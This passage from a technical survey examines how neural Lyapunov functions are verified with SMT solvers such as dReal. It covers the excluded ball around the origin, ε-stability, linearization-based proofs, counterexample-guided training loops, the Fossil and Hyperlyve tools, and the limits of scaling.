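dx/dt = x(0.01 − x²) on [−1, 1], with V = x² and ε = 0.04.

The excluded ball has radius 0.2, and V(0) is zero. Wherever x² ≥ 0.04, V is at least 0.04 and the Lie derivative, 2x²(0.01 − x²), is at most −0.0024. Both bounds are further from zero than dReal's default δ, so both queries must return unsat.

Yet the origin is unstable. For small x the system behaves like dx/dt = 0.01x, so trajectories that start near zero, but not at it, move away. The system has two more equilibria, at 0.1 and −0.1, and every trajectory that does not start at zero settles at one of them. This could easily go unnoticed in simulation as well, because the motion is slow. A trajectory that starts at 0.001 takes about 530 units of time to reach 0.09.

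A system can pass the check even if the origin is not an equilibrium. For dx/dt = 0.05 − x, the same V and the same ball give a Lie derivative of at most −0.06 outside the ball, but all trajectories converge to 0.05. A neural controller whose output at the origin is slightly off would produce this kind of error. Evaluating f at the origin reveals it, although that test would not have helped with the first system. In two or more dimensions, the ball can also contain a small closed orbit, in which case a robot can pass the check and still tremble forever instead of coming to rest.

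### What the check still proves

An unsat answer proves that trajectories end up near the origin, under a condition on the levels of V. Let b be the largest value of V in the excluded ball, and let c be a level whose sublevel set lies inside the domain. If b < c, every trajectory that starts where V ≤ c reaches the set where V ≤ b in finite time and then stays there.

This holds because every state with b < V ≤ c lies outside the ball, so L is at most −m across these states for some m > 0. V therefore falls to b within (c − b)/m units of time. It can't rise above b again, because it would have to increase where L is negative. Control engineers call this property ultimate boundedness. For the system with equilibria at ±0.1, b is 0.04, so the check correctly proves that trajectories starting strictly between −1 and 1 end up within 0.2 of the origin.

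The final set contains the ball but can be much larger. In the earlier example on a square, the candidate was V = x₁² + 100·x₂² and c had to be below 1. With a ball of radius 0.1, b is 100 · 0.01 = 1, so no suitable c exists and the check proves nothing about where trajectories end up. With a ball of radius 0.01, b is 0.01, and trajectories end up in an ellipse that extends 0.1 along the x₁ axis, ten times as far as the ball.

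### Whether the ball is small enough to ignore

Chang and colleagues defend the exclusion by describing disturbances inside the ball as "physically insignificant" and pointing out that the ball does not affect level sets outside it. This defence has some merit, since no sensor measures a state exactly, and a robot that stays within a micrometre of its target is as good as one that converges to it. But the argument depends on the size of the ball, which isn't entirely clear in their experiments.

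Their falsification constraint contains x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, which makes ε a squared radius. They also require √ε to be much smaller than the domain, which treats √ε as a length. The pseudocode, however, lists ε among its inputs as a "radius", although it then tells the solver to use the same constraint. The squared reading has the better support, and the difference matters:

<br>

| System | Radius of the domain | ε in the final check | Ball radius if ε is squared | Ball radius if ε is the radius |
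|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Path following | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Two-link robot | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

<br>

On the squared reading, the pendulum's excluded ball includes a lean of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, which is hard to call insignificant for a rod balanced upright. For the two-link robot, the ball reaches a fifth of the way to the edge of the domain.

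Chang and colleagues used ε = 0.25 during training for all their systems. If ε bounds the squared norm of the state, the excluded ball has radius 0.5, exactly as large as the domain on which they report a valid Lyapunov function for the two-link robot. If they trained on that domain, the solver could search only its outer surface, and only the final check, with ε = 0.01, supports the result. If ε is instead the radius, the ball covered half the distance to the edge of the domain.

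Chang and colleagues advise keeping the tolerance δ far below ε, but they report δ = 0.01 for the solver and no other value for the final checks. If δ stayed at 0.01 when ε was also 0.01, the weakened constraint no longer excluded anything and δ-sat was always a correct answer, though an unsat answer would still have been valid. For the two-link robot and the ducted fan (a model of a landing aircraft), they also report relaxing the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

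Chang and colleagues conclude from an unsat result that the system is provably stable. That conclusion is too strong, whatever the radius. The system with equilibria at ±0.1 passes the same kind of check.

### A weaker notion of stability

One can also keep the exclusion and prove a weaker property. Tan and Platzer (2021), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, list ε-stability among the variants of stability and describe it as a relaxation suited to numerical decision procedures. Their ε is a distance, not a squared distance.

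In the definition of ordinary stability, the radius R within which trajectories must stay can be arbitrarily small. In ε-stability, R must be at least ε, so the system may do anything inside the ball of radius ε, as long as trajectories that start close enough to the origin don't leave it.

A matching kind of certificate, an ε-Lyapunov function, satisfies three conditions. There must be a smaller radius ε′ < ε and positive constants α, β and γ, with β < α, such that

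V(x) ≥ α for every x in D at a distance of ε or more,

V(x) ≤ β for every x within ε′ of the origin,

L(x) ≤ −γ for every x in D at a distance of ε′ or more.

A trajectory that starts within ε′ of the origin has V ≤ β. To leave the larger ball, it would have to cross the shell between the two radii and arrive with V ≥ α. But V falls throughout the shell, so the trajectory cannot leave. The argument does not use the value of V or L at the origin.

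The second condition is the main addition to the falsification constraint. Chang and colleagues' check does not compare the values of V inside the ball with those outside, so the elongated candidate could pass it without confining trajectories to any set inside the domain.

All three conditions hold with some margin, so a δ-complete solver can confirm them once δ is small enough. The constants need no separate search, because it is enough to check that the maximum of V on the inner ball is below its minimum outside the outer ball, and that the maximum of L outside the inner ball is negative. That leaves only ε′, which bisection can find. dReal has proved the conditions for a degree-six polynomial on the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, with ε = 10⁻¹².

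For dx/dt = x(0.01 − x²), V = x² is an ε-Lyapunov function with ε = 0.2. We can take ε′ = 0.15, β = 0.0225, α = 0.04 and γ = 0.0005. The system is therefore accurately described as 0.2-stable even though the origin is unstable, because states that start near the origin never go further than 0.1 from it. No ε-Lyapunov function exists for any ε below 0.1. With the weaker notion, the claim matches what is checked, but a user who needs convergence to the equilibrium still has to examine the inside of the ball.

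### Exact proofs

The ball is a consequence of numerical solving, and exact reasoning can do without it. Tan and Platzer derive a proof rule for KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, that requires V > 0 and L < 0 at every state other than the origin within some positive distance of it. For the damped pendulum dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −sin θ − ω, whose physical energy failed the strict conditions, they give a function that works:

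V = 1 − cos θ + ((θ + ω)² + ω²)/4.

Its Lie derivative simplifies to −(θ·sin θ + ω²)/2. For θ between −π and π, θ·sin θ is positive except at zero, so the derivative is negative everywhere except at the origin.

The proof works because the terms cancel and leave an expression whose sign is obvious. With a trained network, the terms don't cancel this way. If the network is polynomial, as Abate and colleagues' networks with squaring units are, an exact solver can determine the sign instead, but this doesn't work with tanh units. The remaining option is to prove stability inside the ball with a different, simpler function.

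### Completing the proof with a linear approximation

Liu and colleagues do this with a quadratic function. Close to the origin, most systems behave almost like a linear one, so we can write

f(x) = A·x + g(x),

where the matrix A contains the partial derivatives of f at the origin and g is the remainder, which shrinks faster than ‖x‖. If the linear system dx/dt = A·x is asymptotically stable, standard linear algebra gives a matrix P for which the function xᵀPx is positive away from the origin and has Lie derivative −‖x‖² along the linear system. Along the full system, its Lie derivative is

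−‖x‖² + 2xᵀP·g(x).

It remains to show that the second term is smaller than ‖x‖² near the origin. dReal can't check this directly, because both sides are zero at the origin. Liu and colleagues therefore divide out the part that vanishes. By the mean value theorem, if g is zero at the origin, its size at x is at most ‖x‖ times the largest size of its derivative between the origin and x. Write Dg for the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and ‖M‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix M can stretch a vector. It is then enough to find a level c such that

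if xᵀPx ≤ c, then 2·‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r, for some fixed r < 1.

At the origin, Dg is zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ r, which holds with a margin of r instead of zero. dReal can therefore check it without excluding a ball around the origin. If the check passes, the Lie derivative is at most −(1 − r)·‖x‖² throughout the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ c, so the ellipse is a region of attraction.

Liu and colleagues apply this to the reversed Van der Pol oscillator,

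dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ + x₁²x₂.

The linear part is everything except the last term, so g is (0, x₁²x₂). The quadratic function is

xᵀPx = 1.5·x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²,

and differentiating it along the linear part indeed gives −x₁² − x₂². The only nonzero derivatives of g are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², and multiplying out gives

2·‖P·Dg(x)‖ = √5·|x₁|·√(x₁² + 4x₂²).

With r = 0.9999 and c = 0.29, dReal confirms the condition. A hand calculation gives the same result. It shows that the right-hand side is at most about 0.973 in this ellipse and that the condition would fail from about c = 0.298. The ellipse contains a ball of radius 0.4 around the origin, while the balls excluded in Chang and colleagues' final checks have a radius of at most 0.2.

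For the inverted pendulum with the linear controller from earlier, the condition holds in the whole plane. The remainder is sin(x₁) − x₁, whose derivative cos(x₁) − 1 never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so 2·‖P·Dg(x)‖ stays below 0.976 everywhere. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that every trajectory converges to the upright position. In their later paper, they present the method as a remedy for tools that leave out a neighbourhood of the origin.

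The method certifies a smaller region than could be proved with the quadratic function. In the cubic example, P is ½ and the condition becomes 3x² ≤ r, which holds up to |x| = 0.577, while the Lie derivative of x²/2 is negative up to |x| = 1. This matters little, because the quadratic function only has to cover the neighbourhood left out of the check. The method also immediately detects the problem in the system with hidden equilibria, because that system's linear part, dx/dt = 0.01x, is unstable and so no suitable P exists.

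A neural candidate V that has passed the usual check then needs only one more query to connect it to the ellipse. As before, let b be the largest value of V in the excluded ball. The solver looks for a state in the domain with

V(x) ≤ b and xᵀPx > c.

If no point of the set V ≤ b lies outside the ellipse, every trajectory that reaches the set is inside the ellipse and converges to the origin. Liu and colleagues' conditions achieve the same result with an inner and an outer level of the network, without using a ball.

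### When the linear part is not enough

The linear method requires the linear part to be asymptotically stable by itself, so it does not apply to dx/dt = −x³, whose linear part is zero. The origin is still asymptotically stable, since V = x² has the Lie derivative −2x⁴. An ordinary check is also harder here, because at a distance of 0.01 from the origin the Lie derivative is only 2·10⁻⁸ below zero.

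Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, extends the idea to systems of this kind. The leading part of f must be homogeneous of some degree d, which means that multiplying the state by r > 0 multiplies this part by rᵈ. It must also be asymptotically stable by itself. The remaining terms must shrink faster near the origin. The candidate has the form

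V(x) = V₀(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where V₀ is a homogeneous Lyapunov function for the leading part, called the anchor, and N is an ordinary tanh network. The exponential is always positive, so V is zero only at the origin whatever the weights are, and positivity needs no check. (Liu then applies tanh to V to keep its values below 1, which does not change any signs.)

For the decrease, Liu checks the sign of a rescaled quantity,

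Φ(x) = ‖x‖^(1−d) · L(x)/V(x).

Dividing by V and by the right power of the distance removes exactly the factors that vanish. A one-dimensional system shows the effect. For dx/dt = −x³ + x⁵ and V₀ = x²,

Φ(x) = −2 + 2x² + N′(x)·(−x + x³).

If the network's slope N′ is at most 1 in absolute value everywhere, then Φ is at most −2 + 0.02 + 0.1 = −1.88 for |x| ≤ 0.1. This bound holds for every nonzero state in the ball, however close to the origin. By comparison, the unscaled Lie derivative of x² at x = 0.1 is about −0.0002.

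The general proof has the same two parts. Inside a ball of radius ρ, bounds on the leading part, the remaining terms and the slope of the network imply that Φ is negative. Outside the ball, dReal searches the rest of the sublevel set for a state where Φ is above a small negative number. dReal also checks that V exceeds the chosen level on the boundary of the domain. Together, the two parts cover every state of the sublevel set, which Chang and colleagues' check does not.

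One of Liu's two verified examples adds higher-order terms containing sines and cosines to the planar cubic system that has no real-analytic Lyapunov function. An ordinary tanh network is analytic, so it can't be a Lyapunov function for that cubic system. This doesn't rule out the anchor, which depends on the direction x/‖x‖ and so isn't analytic at the origin. For a third system, with ten state variables, Liu could only test the conditions on samples.

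Neither method applies directly to certain stable systems, such as dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂³. The leading part of this system is (−x₁, 0), which keeps x₂ constant and so is not asymptotically stable. The stability of the full system is easy to prove by hand with the function x₁² + x₂².

### Exclusion sizes reported for current tools

Yarbrough and colleagues compare the neighbourhoods that four tools leave out when they check the decrease condition. One of the tools, Fossil, trains networks with squaring units and checks them with dReal.

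<br>

| Tool | Reported size | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil | about 10⁻⁴ | radius |
| LyZNet | about 10⁻² | radius |
| Li and colleagues | about 0.1 | radius after rescaling |
| Hyperlyve | 10⁻⁶ | largest coordinate of the state |

<br>

The numbers are not directly comparable, and Yarbrough and colleagues, who built Hyperlyve, also reported the figures for its three competitors. The figure for Li and colleagues depends on rescaling V to values between 0 and 1, so it can't be read as a distance in the state space. The figure for LyZNet is hard to reconcile with the account of Liu and colleagues, who ran their examples in that tool and used the quadratic function to cover the neighbourhood of the origin. Where that step succeeds, the final proof leaves out no states, even if the network's own check excludes some.

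Hyperlyve can use a small value because its candidates are piecewise linear. Their gradient does not shrink towards the origin, so the Lie derivative shrinks only in proportion to the distance. In the cubic example, V = |x| has a Lie derivative of about −10⁻⁶ at a distance of 10⁻⁶, while for V = x² it is about −2·10⁻¹². Yarbrough and colleagues add that because the gradient is constant on each piece, their current version has to bound only f, which gives tighter bounds than bounding f and the gradient together.

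Even so, they state that floating-point tolerances make it infeasible to exclude only the origin. The system dx/dt = x(10⁻¹⁴ − x²) has equilibria at ±10⁻⁷, which would lie inside Hyperlyve's excluded neighbourhood. An error of that size would hardly matter to a robot, so Chang and colleagues' practical defence is far more convincing at 10⁻⁶ than at 0.2.

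## Counterexamples as training data

When a check fails, dReal returns a small box of states where the candidate violates, or nearly violates, a Lyapunov condition. A state from this box is also a useful training sample, because the earlier samples did not expose the problem. Adding it and training again gives a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS):

1. Draw random states from the domain.
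2. Train the candidate until it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions at all of them.
3. Ask the solver for a state that satisfies the falsification constraint.
4. If the answer is unsat, stop. The candidate has passed.
5. Otherwise, add the returned state to the samples and go back to step 2.

The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ from earlier shows the loop at work. Take the disc of radius 10, without a small ball around the origin, and the candidate V = x₁² + k·x₂², where k > 0 is the only number to learn. The Lie derivative is

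L(x) = 2x₁²(x₂ − 1) − 2k·x₂²,

which is negative at a state with x₂ ≠ 0 exactly when k > x₁²(x₂ − 1)/x₂². One possible run is:

<br>

| Round | k | State returned | L at that state | What the state requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (3, 2) | 10 | k > 2.25 |
| 2 | 3 | (6, 2) | 48 | k > 9 |
| 3 | 10 | (9, 2) | 82 | k > 20.25 |
| 4 | 21 | (9.7, 2) | 20.2 | k > 23.5 |
| 5 | 25 | none (unsat) | | |

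<br>

The condition holds on the whole disc once k is above about 24.04, so the fifth candidate passes.

Abate and colleagues ran the loop on the same system with a network of two squaring neurons and a disc of radius 100. The first network satisfied the conditions at every random sample, but the solver found a counterexample. The second also satisfied them at that state but failed at another, and the third passed the solver's check.

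### Polynomial candidates and a guaranteed end

The loop comes from program synthesis, where Solar-Lezama and colleagues used it in 2006 to fill in missing parts of programs. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues applied it to Lyapunov functions in their 2014 paper *Simulation-Guided Lyapunov Analysis for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*. According to Chang and colleagues, that work already used dReal, but with polynomial candidates.

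In *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018) use an advantage that polynomials have over networks to prove that their loop ends. They look for a control Lyapunov function. At every state, at least one available control input must make this function decrease. For each counterexample x, a "demonstrator" (for example, a slow controller that plans ahead by optimisation) supplies an input u. The next candidate V must satisfy V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x, u) < 0.

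The candidate has the form V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x), with fixed functions gᵢ and unknown coefficients cᵢ. At a given x and u, both conditions are linear inequalities in c. The coefficients that are still possible therefore form a convex region with flat sides, and each counterexample cuts a piece off it.

The learner picks the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside this region. The next counterexample rules out that centre, and the largest ellipsoid in what remains has at most 8/9 of the previous volume. If the coefficients start between −Δ and Δ, and the learner gives up once the ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius ρ, the loop ends after at most about

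r · ln(Δ/ρ) / ln(9/8)

rounds. For ten coefficients, Δ = 10 and ρ = 0.01, that is 587 rounds.

If the learner stops without finding a function, no function of the chosen form works with the demonstrator's inputs, except perhaps one that fails when its coefficients change by less than ρ. A polynomial of higher degree, or the same polynomial with different inputs, might still work. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, Chen (2020) similarly guarantees that the search is finite when the valid candidates fill a full-dimensional region of the parameter space.

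These proofs do not apply to neural candidates, because the Lyapunov conditions at a state are not linear in a network's weights. The weights that satisfy these conditions may not form a convex region, and gradient descent can fail to find any of them.

### The 2019 experiments

Chang and colleagues used the loop to train a neural candidate and a controller together. The network started with random weights. The controller started as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for a system's linear approximation, because they found it hard to learn a good controller from a random start. They tested four simulated systems, each with a two-layer tanh network:

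<br>

| System | State variables | Samples | Iterations | Learning (s) | Falsification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 500 | 430 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Path following | 2 | 500 | 610 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 458 |

<br>

All four runs ended with a candidate that passed, although the last two needed slightly relaxed conditions. The solver took at most 7% of the total time.

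Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. Part of this gain may come from the controller, since training changed it as well as V. For the pendulum, they report that the neural candidate met the conditions on a disc of radius 6, while the region from a sum-of-squares function was an ellipse 1.75 long and 1.2 wide, and the LQR region was 6 long and 0.1 wide. These sizes are not directly comparable, because the disc is where the inequalities hold, and only a sublevel set inside it is a region of attraction.

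In the sum-of-squares comparison, Chang and colleagues say that the function passed the solver's full check, but also that many trajectories starting in its region escape. If the region is a sublevel set inside the domain, passing the check should rule out such escapes. Either the region was not such a set, or the check and the simulations differed, perhaps in the controller.

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about the paper. One called it a very strong contribution. Another found its originality hard to assess because earlier work had trained neural Lyapunov functions and other work had used the same kind of loop with the same solver. This reviewer also thought the paper could be clearer and objected to printing the weight matrices in full. A third thought the experiments would be hard to reproduce and asked how often the method fails and whether it fails more often on larger systems.

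Abate and colleagues gave a partial answer a year later. On four polynomial systems, the 2019 method found Lyapunov functions between radius 0.1 and radius 1 but timed out on larger domains, while their method reached radii of 100 to 1,000. The comparison favours their method because its squaring networks produce purely polynomial queries for these systems, which the exact solver Z3 can handle.

### Fossil, a general tool for the loop

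*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents a tool that runs the loop from a short configuration file. The user enters the equations, the domain, the number of samples, the network's layers and the solver (Z3, dReal or cvc5). One example uses a network with five squaring neurons, trained on 1,000 samples from the unit disc and checked with Z3. A similar example uses dReal and leaves out a ball of radius 0.01 around the origin.

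Fossil keeps the loop separate from the property to be proved. Each kind of certificate has its own module with two functions, one that computes the training loss and one that writes the negated conditions for the solver. A user can add a new kind of certificate by supplying these two functions. One existing kind, the barrier certificate, proves that trajectories from a given set of starting states never enter an unsafe set. Fossil covers seven such properties, including stability, and can train a controller along with the certificate. Abate describes extensions of this approach to systems with random disturbances and to proofs that a computer program terminates.

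For Lyapunov functions, Fossil relies on the bias-free design described earlier to ensure that V(0) = 0, and does not test this condition. However, the paper's dReal example uses a layer of sigmoid neurons, which do not fit this design because the standard sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero. With such a network, the user should evaluate V(0) separately.

Training takes up little of Fossil's running time. In a region-of-attraction benchmark with three state variables and a learned controller, successful runs took 42 seconds on average, of which training took 0.03 seconds. In the 2019 experiments, training took nearly all the time. Extra work to make each counterexample more useful is therefore much more worthwhile in a case like Fossil's, where every avoided query saves time.

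### What spurious counterexamples do to training

dReal may return a state that violates only the δ-weakened condition. Chang and colleagues add such states to the training set and point out that they do no harm to the correctness of the final result. This is true because an unsat answer concerns only the last candidate, however training arrived at its weights.

But a spurious counterexample can stall the loop. In the earlier example, with dx/dt = −x + x³, V = x²/100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, V is a valid Lyapunov function on [−0.9, 0.9], but dReal may return x = 0.1, where L is −0.000198 and so above −δ. The training loss terms max(0, −V) and max(0, L) are both zero at this state, so adding it to the samples contributes nothing to the gradient. If the rest of the loss is also zero, the weights don't change, and the solver can return the same state again.

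A loss that requires a margin larger than δ avoids this. Suppose that, outside the excluded ball, the loss penalises every sample where V is below 0.002 or L is above −0.002. At x = 0.1, V is 0.0001, so training has to make V at least 20 times larger there. If training multiplies V by 20 everywhere, unsat becomes the only correct answer to both queries.

Instead of retraining, users can also repeat the query with a smaller δ.

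Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) take a more favourable view of spurious counterexamples in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*. One of their conditions applies only where the certificate B is exactly zero, a thin set that is hard to search. When the solver times out on it, they search the wider band |B| < 0.05 instead. Some of the counterexamples they find this way are spurious, and they report that training on them makes the next candidate more robust but requires extra rounds. Their loss function includes a margin of 0.1 and rewards samples that exceed it, so even a spurious counterexample can affect the weights. Yarbrough and colleagues, by contrast, see it as an advantage of Hyperlyve that no spurious counterexamples enter the training set.

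### Why the loop may never end

A loop can run forever even when valid candidates exist. In the example with V = x₁² + k·x₂², a learner might raise k just enough to satisfy the latest counterexample. k could then go through 24, 24.03, 24.037 and so on, approaching a limit near 24.04 without passing it, although every k above that limit is valid.

A margin can also guarantee that the loop ends. Suppose that every retrained candidate has L ≤ −m at all stored counterexamples, and that L at any state changes by at most K when the weights move by a distance of 1. A candidate that fails the decrease condition at some state has L ≥ 0 there, while every later candidate has L ≤ −m at the same state, so their weights are at least m/K apart. Only finitely many sets of weights within fixed bounds can be that far from each other, so the loop has to end. The same argument works for positivity. With dReal,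 a failed candidate may have L as low as −δ at the counterexample, so the distance becomes (m − δ)/K and m must exceed δ.

The argument assumes that training always succeeds at the stored states, but gradient descent cannot guarantee this. It can settle on weights that violate a condition at some of those states even though better weights exist. Abate and colleagues use a margin of 0.01 in their loss and still say they cannot guarantee termination. A single solver query may also take too long to answer.

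In practice, users limit the number of rounds. Fossil stops after 10 by default, and Edwards and colleagues allowed 25 or 100 in their main experiments, depending on the property. If a run reaches the limit, users still don't know whether the system is stable. On one two-dimensional polynomial system, ten runs differed only in their random seed. Nine found a Lyapunov function, in 0.01 to 45 seconds, and one failed.

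A failure does not even show that the network was too small. Abate and colleagues varied the number of squaring neurons for the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ on a disc of radius 500. Two neurons timed out, five took 71 seconds, fifty took 12 seconds and two hundred took 372 seconds. All the networks with two hidden layers timed out. Yet two neurons are enough, because

V = x₁² + (250·x₂)²

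has the required form and satisfies both conditions on the whole disc. In general, x₁² + k·x₂² works on a disc of radius R if k is R²/4. So the two-neuron network could represent a solution, and the loop did not find it in time.

If the equilibrium is unstable, no Lyapunov function exists and the search may fail in the same way. Proving instability requires a different argument, such as analyzing the linear part.

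### Getting more from each query

Adding a single state to the training data may change the candidate only near that state. Abate and colleagues observed that networks can overfit to one or two new counterexamples, which leads to long sequences of counterexamples that lie close together. They therefore add 20 random states from around each counterexample. Some of these states may already satisfy the conditions, but training on them does no harm.

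The user could instead find more solutions by adding the constraint x ≠ x̄ after the solver returns a state x̄, then running the query again. Peruffo and colleagues consider this too computationally intensive, because each new state requires another solver call. The next solution may also be very close to the first. With dReal, the constraint has no effect because its δ-weakened form still admits x̄, so the user has to exclude a ball around x̄.

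Peruffo and colleagues generate random points around the counterexample and then move each one along the gradient to where the violation is larger. This needs only evaluations of the network and f, which are fast. In the first round of the example on the disc of radius 10, the solver returned (3, 2), which requires k > 2.25. Adding points within 0.5 of it in each coordinate raises this lower bound on k to at most 3.06. Moving from (3, 2) along the gradient of L leads to about (8.2, 5.8) on the edge of the disc, which requires k > 9.5.

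It is unclear how much adding counterexamples to the training data contributed to Peruffo and colleagues' results. In one benchmark, where an aircraft had to avoid an obstacle, their method learned a certificate from 500 samples in 20 seconds, while an earlier method used about 2.1 million samples and took 53 minutes. They attribute this reduction to starting with few samples and adding counterexamples. But the first candidate passed in this benchmark, so training never used a counterexample. The reduction must have come from other differences, such as the small initial sample or the loss function.

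Gradient ascent stays near the original counterexample and can miss violations elsewhere in the domain. The November 2026 version of Hyperlyve returns one counterexample from every linear piece of the network that violates a condition. For violations of the decrease condition, a local optimiser then searches nearby for the state with the largest violation. Each training round also includes new samples from the whole domain.

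Yarbrough and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, with parameters that make it settle at the origin. On a candidate from early in training, Hyperlyve found the first counterexample after 2.4 seconds and all 221 after 11.8 seconds. Two competing verifiers also found a first counterexample in about 2 seconds, but stopped after finding it. For a two-link robot arm, an early candidate produced 545 counterexamples in 136 seconds.

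Late in training, the Lorenz candidate had only one violating piece left. Hyperlyve found it after 2.7 seconds, but checking all the pieces again took 11.8 seconds. The advantage of many counterexamples per query is therefore largest in the early rounds. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that the extra counterexamples improve training, but they do not compare their results with the same training on one counterexample per round, so the number of rounds saved is unknown.

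## How far SMT checking scales, and the verifiers that compete with it

dReal proves a Lyapunov condition by discarding boxes of states until none are left, so its running time depends mostly on how many boxes it has to examine.

### What makes a check expensive

The difficulty of an SMT check usually depends most on the number of state variables. If a proof needs boxes a tenth as wide as the domain, it takes 10 boxes with one variable, 10,000 with four and a million with six. dReal reduces the number of boxes by using wider ones where the Lyapunov conditions hold by a large margin, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

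The solver needs narrow boxes when margins are small. For the two-neuron network V(x) = 2·tanh(1) − tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1), interval arithmetic can prove positivity next to an excluded ball of radius 0.1 only on boxes narrower than about 0.018. If the radius is 0.01, the boxes must be narrower than about 0.00015, because V is a hundred times smaller there while the interval error for a box of a given width hardly changes. Boxes a hundred times narrower are manageable with one variable, but in four dimensions it takes 100 million of them to fill one wider box.

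A larger domain leaves more volume to check and often makes V harder to find. Yarbrough and colleagues ran Fossil on the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂. It finished in 11.6 seconds on the square from −10 to 10, but did not finish within an hour when they let x₁ range from −100 to 100. Yet V = x₁² + 2,501·x₂² satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on the larger domain, and Fossil's squaring networks can represent it.

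Wider and deeper networks also raise the cost, as does a neural controller, which adds a second network to the decrease query.

### A hardness result

Better pruning cannot remove this growth in every case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking positivity and the decrease condition are both co-NP-complete for ReLU candidates. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Here, that proof is a counterexample. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no algorithm solves all their instances in polynomial time unless P = NP.

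The decrease condition can be hard to check even within a single linear piece of the network. V has a constant gradient g there, so the solver must decide whether g · f(x) reaches zero anywhere in a polytope. If f is quadratic, this means checking a quadratic function over a polytope, a problem Murty and Kabadi proved NP-complete in 1987. For positivity, the hard part is finding the pieces, and even counting them is NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer.

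The problem is in co-NP only if a counterexample can be checked quickly. This is plausible for quadratic dynamics but less clear when f contains sines, where even the exact sign of L at one state can be hard to determine. The problem is hard in the worst case either way, but this does not predict how long a typical check takes.

### Making the problem smaller

Many users of dReal have adapted their candidates to the solver. Wei and colleagues observe that earlier work based its choice of network largely on what the verifier could handle, and cite three SMT-based studies that used networks of only two layers. Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions for their two largest systems, and Liu tested a ten-variable system only on samples.

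Abate and colleagues use squaring networks, which Z3 can check exactly, without a tolerance or an excluded ball, but V and f must both be polynomial. The degree of V doubles with every squaring layer, so three hidden layers give degree 8. In the worst case, the general algorithms for exact real arithmetic take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Exact solving therefore suits small polynomial systems and shallow networks.

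A large system made of weakly coupled parts can be checked one part at a time, as Liu, Meng and colleagues do with vector Lyapunov functions. Consider twenty variables arranged in a ring, each influenced by the next:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + xᵢ³ + 0.1·xᵢ₊₁.

Suppose every variable starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and take Vᵢ = xᵢ² for each. The derivative of Vᵢ depends only on xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, so each query has two variables instead of twenty. Since the coupling term is at most 0.05 in size, Vᵢ decreases whenever |xᵢ| is between 0.0502 and 0.5. All the variables therefore enter a range just over 0.05 on either side of zero. Each time the argument is repeated with the new range, the range shrinks about tenfold again.

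The method can fail on stable systems because it assumes the worst about each neighbour. In the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 2x₁,

the two influences cancel, and V = x₁² + x₂² has the Lie derivative −2x₁² − 2x₂². Checked separately, the limit on |x₁| would have to be more than twice the limit on |x₂|, and the limit on |x₂| more than twice the limit on |x₁|. No pair of limits satisfies both.

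### Bound propagation

Another option is to keep the whole system and compute tighter bounds. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between straight lines instead of constants, so it keeps part of the relation between neurons that interval arithmetic loses.

For example, take V(x) = 1.5232 − tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1) on [0.1, 0.9]. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.15. Bound propagation can use the tangents at x = 0.1:

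tanh(x + 1) ≤ 0.8005 + 0.3592·(x − 0.1)

tanh(x − 1) ≥ −0.7163 + 0.4869·(x − 0.1)

Both inequalities hold on the whole box, because tanh curves downward for positive inputs and upward for negative ones. Substituting them into V gives

V(x) ≥ 0.0064 + 0.1277·(x − 0.1).

The slopes partly cancel because both lines use the same x. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.0064 at x = 0.1, so V is positive on the whole box and no splitting is needed.

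The lower bound depends on the choice of lines, and tangents at the midpoint, x = 0.5, give only −0.086. α,β-CROWN, the best-known verifier of this kind, therefore adjusts its linear bounds by gradient ascent. In a deeper network, it works back from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds until only the state variables remain. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem, as dReal does, but it can process many parts at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It can also split on whether a ReLU neuron is active instead of splitting the box.

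The decrease condition is harder because the Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of V by f, and linear bounds on products are loose. For example, a linear upper bound on x·y over the square from −1 to 1 must be at least 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it is also at least 1 at their midpoint, the centre of the square, where the product is zero.

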